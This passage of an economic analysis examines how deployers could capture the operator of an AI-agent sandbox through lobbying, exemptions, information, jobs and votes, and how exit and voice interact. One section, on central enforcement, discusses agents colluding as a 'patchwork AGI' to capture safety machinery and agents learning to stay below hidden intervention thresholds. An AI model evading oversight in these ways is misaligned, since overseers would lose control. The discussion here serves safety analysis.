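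Even without an exemption, established firms have sometimes wanted regulation. Posner notes that US railways supported the first Interstate Commerce Act because it was meant to prevent price discrimination, which was undermining their cartels. AT&T pressed for state regulation to end competition from other telephone companies. Other groups also supported the rules in both cases, so Posner does not treat the industry's support as decisive evidence that the rules lacked a public purpose.

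A rule with the same terms for every firm can be harder on small ones. Between 1991 and 1998 Chile restricted foreign capital inflows with a measure called the *encaje*. Forbes (2003), in *One Cost of the Chilean Capital Controls*, found that smaller listed firms had trouble financing themselves during those years, and that the larger a firm was, the less trouble it had. No group of listed firms had significant trouble before or after that period.

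Andreasen, Bauducco and Dardati (2024), in *Capital controls and firm performance*, found that the *encaje* did most harm to exporters in capital-intensive industries. Such a firm might want looser rules whatever its size. The *encaje* restricted money coming into Chile, whereas a withdrawal rule restricts money going out, so the burden could fall differently in a sandbox.

According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, the economist Sam Peltzman has pointed to similar effects in the United States. Established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective more easily than small innovators can, and the cost of complying with the 2010 banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market. But Peltzman also observes that industries often, perhaps usually, resist new regulation and start shaping it only once it exists. Large deployers might therefore oppose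 a withdrawal rule at first and defend it later, after they have paid for the staff and systems needed to comply.

### Why no group gets everything

Stigler recognised that industries do not get exactly the rules that would maximise their profits. When the US government shared out oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily consumption and the largest 3.8%, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. Official procedures also caused expensive delays, and powerful outsiders demanded concessions, such as television channels for small communities, which brought in less revenue.

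*Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (Peltzman, 1976) explained such compromises with a model of a regulator that wants as much political support as possible. Raising an industry's price wins support from producers and loses it among consumers. The regulator keeps raising the price until a further increase would lose as much support as it gains.

If the regulator needs some support from both producers and consumers, this price will normally fall between the competitive price and the monopoly price. Profit peaks at the monopoly price, so a slight reduction from there costs producers almost nothing but benefits consumers, and the regulator gains by making it. At the competitive price, producers normally value a small increase more than consumers mind it, so the regulator gains by raising the price.

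A withdrawal fee differs slightly, because every percentage point is worth the same $10 million to deployers when V is $1 billion. A compromise then depends on how people react to each cut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first one-point cut gains the operator 10 units of support from deployers and loses it 3 from outsiders. The second gains 8 and loses 5, and the third would gain 6 and lose 7. The operator stops after two cuts, leaving the fee at 8%, so a campaign to lower it from 10% to 5% may end in between.

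This protects outsiders only if they learn about the cuts. Otherwise they withdraw no support, and the operator has no reason to stop at 8%. Peltzman's regulator responds to the harm that people notice and object to, which may be much less than the harm they suffer.

An operator balancing support in this way would probably mix the three requests. It might create a fast lane for the large deployers, cut the fee slightly for the 40,000 small ones, and make newcomers wait longer for their first withdrawal. Firms that have not yet entered are the easiest group to disappoint, since many won't know they have anything to object to.

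### Who gained when Malaysia closed its boundary

Malaysia's experience shows that firms can gain when a government restricts the movement of money across a boundary. In September 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, Malaysia imposed capital controls, which are limits on moving money across a country's borders. Johnson and Mitton (2001), in *Cronyism and Capital Controls*, examined whether stock market investors expected politically connected firms to benefit.

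The study covered 424 firms and used a book written before the crisis to identify those with close ties to leading politicians. It then compared stock returns, allowing for differences in size, debt and industry. From July 1997 to August 1998, connected firms returned about 8 percentage points less than others. In September 1998 they returned about 14 points more.

The September gain went to firms tied to one side of a political struggle. Firms connected to the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, or his allies did about 20 points better than unconnected firms. Those connected mainly to his deputy, Anwar Ibrahim, did about 6 points worse, though there were only 14 of them. The Mahathir-connected firms gained $5 billion in market value that month, and Johnson and Mitton attribute about 32% of that gain to political connections.

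Their explanation is that the controls gave the government a screen behind which to support favoured firms. One example is Renong, a troubled company with a well-connected chairman. In November 1997 the authorities waived stock market rules so that one of its subsidiaries could rescue it, and the market fell sharply. Some observers concluded that further support for favoured firms would be difficult. In October 1998, with the controls in place, the government took over and paid off some of Renong's debts.

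If this explanation is right, firms that relied on foreign capital should have gained less, because the controls also cut them off from it. Among financial firms connected to Mahathir, those without access to foreign capital outperformed unconnected firms by 54 points, and those with access outperformed them by only 22. For non-financial firms the difference was tiny, and Johnson and Mitton say this part of their evidence is not especially strong.

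Timing is a more serious problem, because the government announced the controls on 1 September and Mahathir dismissed Anwar the next day. Anwar had also been finance minister and had kept a tight budget, so his departure alone could have raised hopes of subsidies. Johnson and Mitton checked three other months in which the market rose strongly and found no special gain for connected firms. This makes it unlikely that such firms simply did well in any recovery, but it cannot separate the effect of the controls from that of the dismissal.

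Later evidence on whether the expected favours arrived is mixed. *Malaysian Capital Controls* (2006) found from company accounts that connected firms outperformed others before the crisis but not afterwards. Either they received less help than investors had expected, or the help did not appear in the accounts.

The study shows which firms gained in the month the controls began, but it does not show that any firm lobbied for them. The gains also seem to have depended on a firm's connections, so a deployer with no special relationship to the operator would have little reason to expect similar gains from a closed sandbox.

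### Firms that lobbied to open a boundary

*Political Cleavages within Industry* (Kim, 2017) provides more direct evidence of what firms request. Kim used mandatory US lobbying reports to study publicly traded manufacturers. Productive exporters were more likely to lobby for lower tariffs, especially if their products were distinctive. Tariffs also tended to be lower on distinctive products.

In Kim's explanation, an exporter with a distinctive product does not face a collective action problem. When countries lower their tariffs on such a product together, the exporter can sell more abroad, and few competitors make anything similar enough to share the benefit. Domestic producers also have less reason to resist, because their customers are unlikely to switch to an import that differs from what they usually buy.

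*The breakdown of industrial opposition to trade* (2017) supports this with data on industry attitudes to fifteen US trade agreements. Where products were distinctive, firms again tended to support trade individually, without waiting for the rest of their industry.

These findings can be true even though Bombardini and Trebbi found firms with distinctive products lobbying individually for protection. A distinctive product gives a firm a reason to lobby alone, but what the firm asks for depends on where it makes its money. An exporter gains from open markets, while a firm that sells mainly at home may gain more from a tariff on imports.

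By analogy, a deployer that needs to spend its earnings outside the sandbox would want it to be easier to move them out, while one that uses them to buy services from other agents would care less. But Kim's exporters often lobbied on their own products, so they do not show that firms want a general loosening of restrictions. Suppose the operator cut the fee only on earnings from checking legal contracts, and one deployer did nearly all of that work. The lower fee would be public and open to everyone, but that deployer would get almost all the benefit.

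### Which request would a large deployer choose?

A large deployer would be most likely to favour looser rules for everyone if it needed to take most of its earnings out of the sandbox, newcomers could not easily copy its business, and it believed it could not get an exemption for itself. For example, if software automatically charged every deployer the same fee and the operator could not override it, a firm that wanted to pay less would have to seek a lower fee for everyone.

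Where the operator has discretion, a large deployer will usually prefer an exemption to a looser rule for everyone. An exemption saves the deployer as much, gives it an advantage over its rivals and draws less opposition from outsiders. The main risk is that other large deployers find out and either block the exemption or win the same terms. An exemption is therefore most attractive when it is hard to detect, or when the deployer can claim that its own operations are unusually safe.

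Very few deployers would want the boundary closed to everyone. A firm with $300 million inside would gain nothing from being unable to withdraw it, unless it could spend the money inside or expected help from the operator, as some Malaysian firms apparently did from their government. Deployers are much more likely to ask for the boundary to be closed only to rivals or newcomers, especially if they fear new competition more than they dislike the fee.

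A deployer may also lobby for different rules as it grows. A newcomer that wants to attract customers with low prices has good reason to campaign against a long wait before its first withdrawal. Once it has served that wait, the rule protects it from newer competitors.

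## How could an operator be brought to yield?

A deployer needs the operator's agreement to get what it wants. An operator yields when it grants something that its mandate gives it good reason to refuse, and mandates differ greatly between kinds of operator.

### What is each kind of operator for?

Nobody has decided who would run a large sandbox, but five kinds of body could. The entries below are inferences from how such bodies usually work.

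| Operator | Where its mandate comes from | What capture would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Public agency | A law, usually meant to protect the public | It repeatedly favours deployers where the law requires it to protect outsiders |
| Non-profit foundation | A charter with a public or technical purpose | It puts the deployers that fund it ahead of that purpose |
| Industry consortium | An agreement among member firms | It serves a few members at the expense of the rest, or breaks the members' promises to outsiders |
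| Company | Its owners, plus the terms of any licence or contract | Its staff favour a deployer over the owners, or it evades the terms of its licence |
| Vote of token holders | The sandbox's founding rules | A bloc of deployers votes away a protection that those rules were meant to secure |

Capture is easiest to recognise in a public agency, because anyone can compare its decisions with the law. A consortium is harder to judge because its members write the rules that bind them, and a vote to lower their own fee may serve the purpose they founded it for. But it would still be capture if the members had promised a government to keep the reserve at a certain size and three large members persuaded the consortium to break that promise.

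Capture is hardest to judge when the operator is a company. A company that cuts fees for its three biggest customers is probably doing what its owners want, and many people would say it has not been captured. They are right if the company never undertook to protect outsiders. Outsiders can still complain that somebody let the company run a gate whose failures cost them money, but that complaint is about the choice of operator.

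Often, though, the company will have made commitments. A government would probably let a private firm run a large sandbox only if the firm kept a reserve to cover outsiders' losses, and deployers who persuaded it to run that reserve down would be making it depart from its mandate. The owners can be victims too, for example if a manager who hopes to work for the largest deployer gives that deployer an unnecessary discount. A company that runs its own agents in the sandbox is both operator and deployer, so it can favour itself without any lobbying. A smaller reserve leaves outsiders just as exposed to losses whether or not the decision to shrink it counts as capture.

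### Who sets the rules for agents today?

No existing body sets a withdrawal rule for a sandbox, but several set technical rules for agents. The Agentic AI Foundation is a useful example because it publishes the price of a seat. It belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. One of its first three projects is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI systems use outside tools and data. The project's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) lists Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the foundation's co-founders, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cloudflare and Bloomberg as supporters.

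These eight firms are the Agentic AI Foundation's Platinum members. Each pays $350,000 and is guaranteed a seat on the Governing Board. The tier is full at eight members, so a newcomer cannot buy a place. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect one representative between them. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on how many people they employ. Non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free as Associates, but without a vote.

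The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* lists eight people. Seven work for Platinum members: AWS (chair), Google (treasurer), OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Anthropic and Bloomberg. The eighth, from Shopify, represents the Gold members. Nobody from Block is listed, but Block has a seat on the Technical Committee, which reviews proposals for new projects. That committee has one member from each Platinum firm, and the foundation lists Anthropic as chair and Microsoft as co-chair.

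The Agentic AI Foundation had 305 members by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Firms that make up less than 3% of the membership hold seven of the eight listed board seats. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency, joined that autumn as an Associate, so it cannot vote.

This is not evidence of capture, because the founders openly designed the foundation this way and it can plausibly claim to be doing its job. Nalley (2026), who chairs the board and works for AWS, describes that job in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* as ensuring that important agent technologies develop openly and not under the control of a few companies. Nalley adds that anyone can watch the Technical Committee's meetings and that members of every tier can join its working groups, including one on agentic commerce. The board decides on budgets, investments and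 new projects, but Model Context Protocol reports that each project keeps control of its own technical direction.

If a body built like this one ran the gate of a sandbox, people who lose money when a reserve runs short would have no vote, while the firms with the most to withdraw could each have a seat. The largest deployer in the running example saves $15 million a year from a lower fee when V is $1 billion, so a seat with dues of $350,000 would pay for itself if it raised the chance of a fee cut by a little over two percentage points.

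The foundation that looks after the payment protocol x402 deals more directly with money. The Linux Foundation (2026) lists 17 of the x402 Foundation's 40 launch members as Premier, including Coinbase and Circle, which issues USDC. AWS, Google and Cloudflare are in the top tier of both foundations. According to Solana Compass' *Linux Foundation Launches x402 Foundation as Open Standards Body* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency trade site, Premier members hold the board seats. The Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation* describes the body as "led by the industry, for the industry".

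### Central enforcement as a target

A sandbox needs more central machinery than a technical standard does. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose a central register that ties every agent to a legal owner, automatic halts when trading becomes unstable, and the power to freeze an agent's assets. They recognise that this machinery is itself a vulnerability, because whoever captured it could disable or bypass the safety mechanisms, or in the worst case use them as weapons. For example, a deployer with influence over the automatic halts might make them stop its rivals' agents slightly too often.

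They name powerful human interests and a "patchwork AGI" as possible captors. "Patchwork AGI" is their term for a network of limited agents that combine their skills until together they are as capable as a person across most tasks. They don't explain how either captor would do it, and say only that the governors must stay accountable and incorruptible.

The second possibility fits poorly with Olson's theory of lobbying, in which the small members of a group fail to organise because each bears its own costs and gets only a small share of the benefit. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can exchange information at very high bandwidth and may be copies of one model. If the agents of thousands of small deployers began to pursue a shared aim of their own, free-riding might not hold them back as it does their owners. This is speculation about future systems, and the rest of this section covers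 only human interests.

One proposed safeguard is to keep participants from knowing the exact conditions that trigger an intervention, since a capable agent would otherwise learn to stay just below the threshold. This is sensible, and financial auditors do something similar, but it could also make favours harder to detect. If only the operator knows the threshold, nobody else can tell whether it has set a higher one for a particular deployer.

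### What do people who watch AI policy say about influence?

The best evidence on how AI firms try to influence rule-setters comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. In January and February 2024, they carried out 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. None of the experts then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed each expert a list of channels of influence taken from earlier social science, and asked them to name any missing channels and say which mattered most at the time.

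Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, influence through academics in 10 and the selective release of information in 9. Seven experts pointed to the social or intellectual status of people in the industry, and seven to influence through the media. Only four considered donations and gifts important at the time.

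These numbers reflect which channels experts mentioned, and a widely noticed channel does not necessarily work. Private favours would be hard for anyone outside a company to see. Wei and colleagues also left bribes and private threats out of their discussion because they thought them less relevant to the United States. They may be more relevant to a sandbox run by a company or a token vote, where a payment that would be a crime if made to an official could pass as an ordinary business deal.

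Most of the experts did not believe that firms had captured US AI policy, though many worried about the firms' influence. They most feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed firms using regulation against competitors, as Stigler's established firms do when they seek controls on entry. One of the three thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The subject may have come up so rarely because little AI regulation was in force in early 2024, so firms had few rules to defend.

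The interviews also show why it helps to judge an operator against a mandate. Wei and colleagues define capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. When they asked what AI regulation should achieve, their interviewees named 14 different goals between them. If a sandbox had a written mandate to protect outsiders, people could at least judge its operator without first agreeing on what the public interest is.

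### Money and fees

Many operators would depend on money from the firms they govern. Suppose that a tenth of the withdrawal fee pays for the operator's staff and the rest goes into the reserve. If V is $1 billion and the fee is 10%, the staff budget is $10 million, of which the largest deployer supplies $3 million. The staff would know that their budget would shrink if that deployer withdrew less or left, so the deployer could influence them without offering a bribe.

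Halving the fee would halve the operator's budget unless withdrawals doubled, so the operator has a reason to resist a general cut. Exempting only the largest deployer would cost the operator just $1.5 million a year, which the deployer could easily make up through sponsorship or free monitoring software. An operator funded by fees may therefore resist lowering the published rate but be quite willing to grant exceptions.

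### Information

Even an honest operator depends on deployers to learn what happens inside the sandbox. Deployers know how their agents behave, which failures they have fixed and how often outsiders have complained to them.

Laffont and Tirole built a formal theory of capture on this dependence in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, a legislature employs an agency to supervise a firm whose costs the legislature cannot observe. A low-cost firm would like to pass for a high-cost one because it would then receive more generous terms. The agency sometimes discovers the firm's true costs. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it finds and report that it learned nothing, so the firm has a reason to reward it for silence. The firm would pay at most what it stands to lose if the legislature finds out.

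The same thing could happen inside an operator. Suppose the governing board charges 5% to deployers it believes are safe and 10% to risky ones, and its inspectors find that the largest deployer is risky. The deployer will pay an extra $15 million a year if the inspectors report this, but the board will never find out if they stay silent.

The legislature in Laffont and Tirole's model has two defences. It can pay the agency for damaging evidence, and the payment has to be worth as much to the agency as the firm's offer. Favours such as a future job or a holiday are usually worth less to an official than they cost the firm. If each dollar the firm spends is worth only 40 cents to the official, a $6 million reward would match a $15 million offer. The legislature can also reduce what the firm gains from secrecy. If the board charged safe deployers 8% and risky ones 10%, the largest deployer would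 gain only $6 million from the inspectors' silence. But this rule is cruder, because safe deployers pay almost as much as risky ones, which gives deployers less reason to become safe.

The model also predicts that a group has most power when it benefits from the rule-setter's ignorance, because it then only needs the agency to keep quiet. Deployers that hide risks benefit from this silence, while the outsiders who bear those risks would benefit from disclosure. This gives deployers an advantage even without having more money.

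Deployers could influence the operator's information without hiding anything, by supplying the definition it uses to count outside losses. If a loss counted only when the victim proved its cause within 30 days, most losses would never appear in the figures and the reserve would look too large. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have better statistics and can produce more of them.

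An automatic rule would still leave many technical details open to lobbying. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes a scheme in which an agent takes three tests, which measure whether it keeps to its instructions, resists invented claims and responds properly to ethical conflicts. Its lowest result decides its tier, and each tier has a ceiling on the penalties that the agent could owe on its current contracts. Certificates lose force over time, and random audits catch agents that get worse between tests. Baxi proves that no agent's exposure to penalties can exceed the ceiling for its tier. But the proof works for any set of pass marks and ceilings, so somebody still has to choose them. A deployer whose agents keep narrowly failing one test could ask for a lower pass mark, and very few outsiders would recognise the change as a favour.

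### Jobs

Deployers most want to hire the people who understand a sandbox well enough to regulate it. An inspector who hopes to work for the largest deployer in two years may be lenient with it now, even if the two have no agreement. Hiring from deployers can also influence an operator, because the new employees bring their former employer's habits of thought along with their expertise.

Experts disagreed about how much the jobs channel mattered in AI policy in 2024, but some expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret. Two of them independently mentioned a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then, according to Wei and colleagues, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from requirements. This is one of the few documented cases that combine the jobs channel with a request for something close to a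 private exemption.

The Agentic AI Foundation says its executive director previously held senior posts at Google and AT&T, and its chief technology officer was head of open source at Block. Qualified people with no such history would be hard to find, so an operator that refused to hire from industry would lack expertise. An operator could more easily make staff wait before moving to a deployer.

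### Votes

In a consortium or a token vote, deployers may not need to persuade anyone. Suppose each deployer has votes in proportion to its holdings inside the sandbox, and outsiders have none. The three large deployers have 60% of the votes and can halve the fee whenever they agree. The largest has 30%, which is a majority if less than 60% of the votes are cast. Turnout might well be low, because small deployers with $500 a year at stake have little reason to study a proposal.

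A rule requiring more than 60% to change the fee would stop the three from acting alone. It would do little to help outsiders, because the small deployers would also save money from the cut and have no reason to block it.

### Shared outlook

An operator's staff can come to see the world as deployers do without receiving anything from them, because they go to the same conferences, read the same research and admire the same engineers. An expert who spoke to Wei and colleagues thought that AI auditors were already under some indirect influence of this kind, since they go to some of the same events as people from industry. An operator's staff may sincerely conclude that a fast withdrawal is a sign of a healthy market and that outsiders who complain do not understand the technology.

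This is the hardest channel to prove and possibly the hardest to close. Many of the experts thought that targeted measures against it would not work. It also doesn't always meet the definition of capture used here, which requires the shift to come through the group's own efforts. Deployers paying for the conferences to win the operator over would count, but outsiders can suffer the same neglect simply because everyone comes from the same small profession, which would not be capture under this definition.

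### How much would a rule change cost?

The channels differ, but most of them give the operator or its staff something of value. Grossman and Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1994) offers a way to put a price on the result. Their subject is trade policy. Organised industries tell the government how much they would contribute under each possible tariff, and the government chooses the policy that gives it the highest value of

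C + aW

where C is total contributions, W is the total welfare of everyone affected, and a is the weight that the government gives to welfare. If a is 2, a policy that does $1 million of net harm needs at least $2 million in contributions. A lobby with no organised opponent pays just enough to make the government accept, and keeps the rest of its gain.

In the running example, the lower fee saves deployers 5% of V and costs outsiders 6%, so it reduces total welfare by 1% of V. The operator therefore wants at least 0.01aV for agreeing. The three large deployers together save 3% of V, and they also have to spend $2 million on the campaign, none of which reaches the operator. They can profitably buy the cut if

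V(0.03 − 0.01a) ≥ $2 million

This holds once V reaches $100 million if a is 1, $200 million if a is 2, and $2 billion if a is 2.9. If a is 3 or more, the operator wants at least as much as the three deployers would save, so the deal is not worthwhile at any V. Growth helps the deployers here only by making the $2 million campaign small compared with the savings.

The type of request makes a large difference. When V is $1 billion:

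| Request | Who pays | What they save | Net harm to everyone together | Highest a at which the deal pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General cut | Three large deployers | $30 million | $10 million | 2.8 |
| General cut | Largest deployer alone | $15 million | $10 million | 1.3 |
| Private exemption | Largest deployer alone | $15 million | $3 million | 4.3 |

The exemption does less harm than a general cut because only one deployer's fee falls. Outsiders lose $18 million and the deployer gains $15 million, a net loss of $3 million. With a general cut, the largest deployer would have to compensate the operator for the harm done by lowering everyone's fee, but would collect less than a third of the savings.

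Suppose a is 2. The general cut then costs $20 million in contributions, and after the campaign the three deployers have $8 million left between them. If they shared this in proportion to their savings, the largest would get $4 million. An exemption would cost it $6 million in contributions and $2 million for the campaign, leaving it $7 million. So a large deployer might choose the exemption even if its two rivals were willing to pay their full share of a joint campaign. This calculation leaves out the price advantage it would gain over them and the resistance they would put up.

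### What the prices depend on

No one has measured the weight a for the operator of a sandbox. An agency whose staff draw fixed salaries and risk prison for taking bribes presumably has a higher a than a company that earns its revenue from deployers' fees, but this is a guess. The weight could change over time, for instance if an operator became more dependent on its largest payers as it grew.

The model assumes that both sides keep their promises. A court will not enforce a secret bargain with an official, so a deployer may pay and get nothing. Slow exchanges, such as years of sponsorship in return for years of favourable decisions, partly solve this problem because either side can stop if the other does.

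Outsiders' lack of a lobby also matters. In Grossman and Helpman's model, lobbies cancel each other out if everybody belongs to one, and the government then chooses the policy that is best for welfare, though it may still collect contributions. If a is 2 and the three large deployers have already paid for their campaign, they could offer up to $30 million for the cut, $10 million more than the operator needs. Organised outsiders would have to offer $10 million, or $5 each, to keep a fee that the operator's mandate already required it to keep, so an operator could earn money by appearing willing to consider bad proposals.

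An operator that balances everyone's interests is much cheaper to win over than one with a narrow duty to outsiders, even if both care equally about doing their job. W includes the deployers' own savings, but the operator in the running example is supposed to protect outsiders. If it counted only outsiders' losses, the relevant harm would be 6% of V instead of 1%. The three large deployers could then never buy the general cut if a were 0.5 or more, and at a V of $1 billion the largest could buy its exemption only if a were about 0.7 or less.

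The most important assumption is that harm grows in proportion to V. It might grow faster, because a larger sandbox has more connections to the outside economy through which a failure can spread. Suppose that when V is $2 billion, the smaller reserve costs outsiders 12% of V instead of 6%. The cut would then do $140 million of net harm and save the three large deployers $60 million. They could buy it only from an operator with an a of about 0.4 or less, so growth would have made the operator harder to sway.

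Harm might also grow more slowly than V. If outsiders' losses stayed at $60 million while V doubled to $2 billion, deployers would save $100 million and the cut would raise total welfare by $40 million. An operator that maximised C + aW would grant the cut without any payment. An operator with a duty to outsiders would still have to refuse, unless deployers covered the $60 million from their savings.

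## How do exit and voice interact as the value inside grows?

So far the deployers have stayed in the sandbox whatever the operator decided. A deployer that can leave has another way to put pressure on the operator, because the operator would lose its business. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described the choice between *exit*, which means leaving an organisation or taking one's custom elsewhere, and *voice*, which means trying to change the organisation from within. Lobbying is a form of voice.

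### How each option affects the other

If people cannot leave, their only option is voice. Customers of a town's only water company, for example, can complain but cannot switch. Hirschman therefore expected customers to complain more when they had fewer alternatives.

When customers can leave, voice becomes an alternative to exit. A dissatisfied customer can leave for a fairly certain improvement elsewhere, or stay and hope that things improve. Hirschman thought many would stay if they expected to have some influence, but he also worried that people never learn to complain well where leaving is easy.

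Being able to leave also makes members' complaints more effective, because an organisation has a reason to listen to members it might lose. Easy exit can therefore make members less likely to complain but more likely to succeed if they do.

Who leaves first also matters. When quality falls, the first to leave may be the people who care most about quality, especially if they can get something better by paying more. Parents who move their children out of a declining state school, for example, are often the ones who would have fought hardest to improve it. A price rise, by contrast, first drives away buyers who barely thought the product worth the old price.

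A withdrawal fee is a price, and raising it would probably drive out deployers who gain little from being in the sandbox. A delay is more like a fall in quality, and a longer one would drive out deployers whose business depends on speed. They may know better than anyone what is wrong with the operator's checks.

Managers may even be glad to see their critics leave. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian state railway. Competition from trucks didn't force the railway to improve its poor performance, because the government covered its losses and the shippers most likely to complain had already switched to trucks. An operator with a guaranteed budget could be equally relieved when a demanding deployer left.

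### From a check on kings to capital flight

*Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) applied the idea to governments. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, trade created wealth that could cross borders, including ships, company shares and bills of exchange, which merchants used to send money abroad. Montesquieu welcomed this because a king could seize land but not money that its owner had already sent elsewhere, and so had to govern more wisely than he might have wished.

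Adam Smith made a similar point about taxation. Landowners cannot move their land, but owners of capital can move it to a country with lighter taxes, taking away the work it supported. David Hume was more hostile towards holders of government debt, who could live anywhere on their income and had no ties to the state that paid it.

By the 1970s Hirschman saw the same mobility as an obstacle to reform. Wealthy people often moved their money out of countries that planned to tax their privileges or share the gains from growth more evenly. *The politics of capital flight* (1994) adds that new technology and closer ties between economies had greatly increased this power since Montesquieu's time.

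A deployer's ability to leave a sandbox could also help or harm. The threat of departures would protect deployers from abuse if the operator doubled its fee to pay for luxurious offices, but it would stop the operator from protecting outsiders if the fee doubled because outside losses had doubled.

Hirschman also expected owners of capital in the largest and most powerful countries to feel that they have nowhere else to go, and so to put their effort into influencing public opinion and policy. In smaller countries, they can move their money more easily. He conceded that this account did not fit an important group of small countries.

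By analogy, deployers would be more likely to leave a sandbox that had many rivals, and more likely to lobby the operator of one that dominated its market. A sandbox could move from the first position to the second as it grows. Agents need other agents to trade with, so a sandbox that doubles in size may become harder to replace, even for a deployer that could easily afford to move.

### Using voice to buy exit

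Hirschman later observed that in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* he had generally treated exit as costless, except for people who felt loyal, and voice as costly. A shopper who dislikes one baker's bread can go to another, but a deployer that wants to take its earnings out of a sandbox has to pay the fee, wait out the delay and stay under the cap. The operator sets this withdrawal rule, so it controls much of what makes exit difficult.

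Lobbying over the withdrawal rule is unusual because successful voice can make exit easier. A shopper who persuades a baker to make better bread has less reason to leave. A deployer that persuades the operator to halve the withdrawal fee gets better terms on its future earnings, but it can also leave more cheaply with what it already holds.

The rule applies only to value that a deployer takes out. A deployer can leave its existing holdings in place and send new agents and money to another venue without paying the first operator a fee. It might keep its old business running for years while all its growth happens elsewhere.

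A deployer might also disguise a withdrawal. Desai, Foley and Hines (2006), in *Capital Controls, Liberalizations, and Foreign Direct Investment*, found that American multinationals tried to get around capital controls by reporting lower profits in the countries that imposed them and sending dividends home more often. The controls reduced reported profits by about as much as a 27% higher corporate tax rate would have. In a sandbox, a deployer's agents could check contracts for a sister company at a tenth of the usual price. The sister company could then charge customers outside the sandbox the full price, and the profit would appear outside without a withdrawal.

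### When would leaving pay?

Suppose the largest deployer could move all its holdings to a rival venue. Moving would cost $5 million for new software, contracts and staff, plus the 10% withdrawal fee. Better trading conditions there would be worth 12% of its holdings. These figures, like the rest of the running example, are invented.

The deployer holds 30% of V, so the rival venue is worth 0.12 × 0.3V to it and the fee costs it 0.10 × 0.3V. The difference, 0.006V, exceeds $5 million once V passes about $833 million.

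| | V = $500 million | V = $1 billion | V = $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deployer's holdings | $150 million | $300 million | $600 million |
| Cost of leaving | $20 million | $35 million | $65 million |
| Cost as a share of holdings | 13.3% | 11.7% | 10.8% |
| Value of the rival venue | $18 million | $36 million | $72 million |
| Gain or loss from leaving | loses $2 million | gains $1 million | gains $7 million |

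As V grows, leaving costs the deployer more dollars but a smaller share of what it holds, because the $5 million part of the cost stays fixed.

A small deployer with $10,000 inside when V is $1 billion would lose $1,800 by leaving, because it would gain $1,200 from the rival venue but pay $1,000 in fees and $2,000 to move. It would need more than $100,000 inside to gain by leaving, so if its share stayed the same, V would have to pass $10 billion. If the second and third deployers also face moving costs of $5 million, V would have to pass $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, respectively, before they gained by leaving, so at $1 billion only the largest deployer can credibly threaten to leave.

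The largest deployer has a reason to lobby long before it has a reason to leave, since a campaign for a lower fee pays for itself once V passes $133 million. Between $133 million and $833 million, it would gain from lobbying but would not carry out a threat to leave. Even at $1 billion, leaving would gain it only $1 million, while a $2 million campaign that used the threat of leaving to halve the fee would save it $15 million in a year.

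The $833 million threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If the rival venue were worth only 11% of holdings, V would have to reach $1.67 billion. If it were worth 10% or less, the deployer would never leave, however large V became. Moving costs might also grow with the business, and at 2% of holdings they would cancel the whole gain from moving.

The calculation also assumes that the money would otherwise have stayed inside, for example to pay other agents. A deployer that was about to withdraw the money anyway would owe the fee whether or not it moved. Only the $5 million would then count against moving, and the threshold would fall to about $139 million. The fee therefore discourages deployers that keep reinvesting inside from leaving, but has little effect on those that regularly withdraw all their earnings, as the deployers in the running example do.

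New business is easier to move than old holdings. Suppose the largest deployer could earn the same income in another venue that charged 5%. If it sent all its new business there, it would save 1.5% of V in a year, which covers a $5 million set-up cost once V passes $333 million. Even if withdrawals were capped at $50 million a year, so that a deployer needed six years to take out $300 million, it could redirect its new agents immediately.

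### Better service or a higher wall

An operator that fears departures can make the sandbox more attractive or make leaving harder. Hirschman found examples of both among states. Heavy emigration from Ireland in the 1950s led to a national plan for economic development in 1958. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though perhaps partly because Britain had less work to offer. East Germany, which was also losing many people, built the Berlin Wall in 1961.

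If the operator in the example raised the withdrawal fee from 10% to 12%, leaving with existing holdings would no longer be worthwhile at any V. But the higher fee would give deployers a stronger reason to lobby and to send new business elsewhere. Newcomers might also hesitate to bring money into a market that had just made it more expensive to withdraw it.

An operator could instead pay its largest deployer to stay, as Google did with some large developers on its app store. Such a payment makes exit less attractive, whereas cutting the withdrawal fee makes exit cheaper.

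### Why a good exit option can silence people

Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006) set out to explain how exit could both strengthen voice and discourage it. In the model, an organisation's leaders and members divide a benefit of size 1. Members receive x and leaders keep 1 − x.

The members first decide whether to organise, which reduces their payoff by w. If they organise, they bargain with the leaders over x. If they do not, the leaders make a single offer, which the members can accept or reject. If the members leave, they get a payoff of q_C and the leaders get q_L. These two payoffs add up to less than 1, so some agreement would always make both sides better off than a departure.

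Unorganised members receive only q_C, because the leaders offer just enough to keep them. Organised members also get half of the surplus that both sides gain by avoiding exit, which brings their share to

(1 + q_C − q_L)/2

They organise if the extra amount is worth more than it costs, which means that

w < (1 − q_C − q_L)/2

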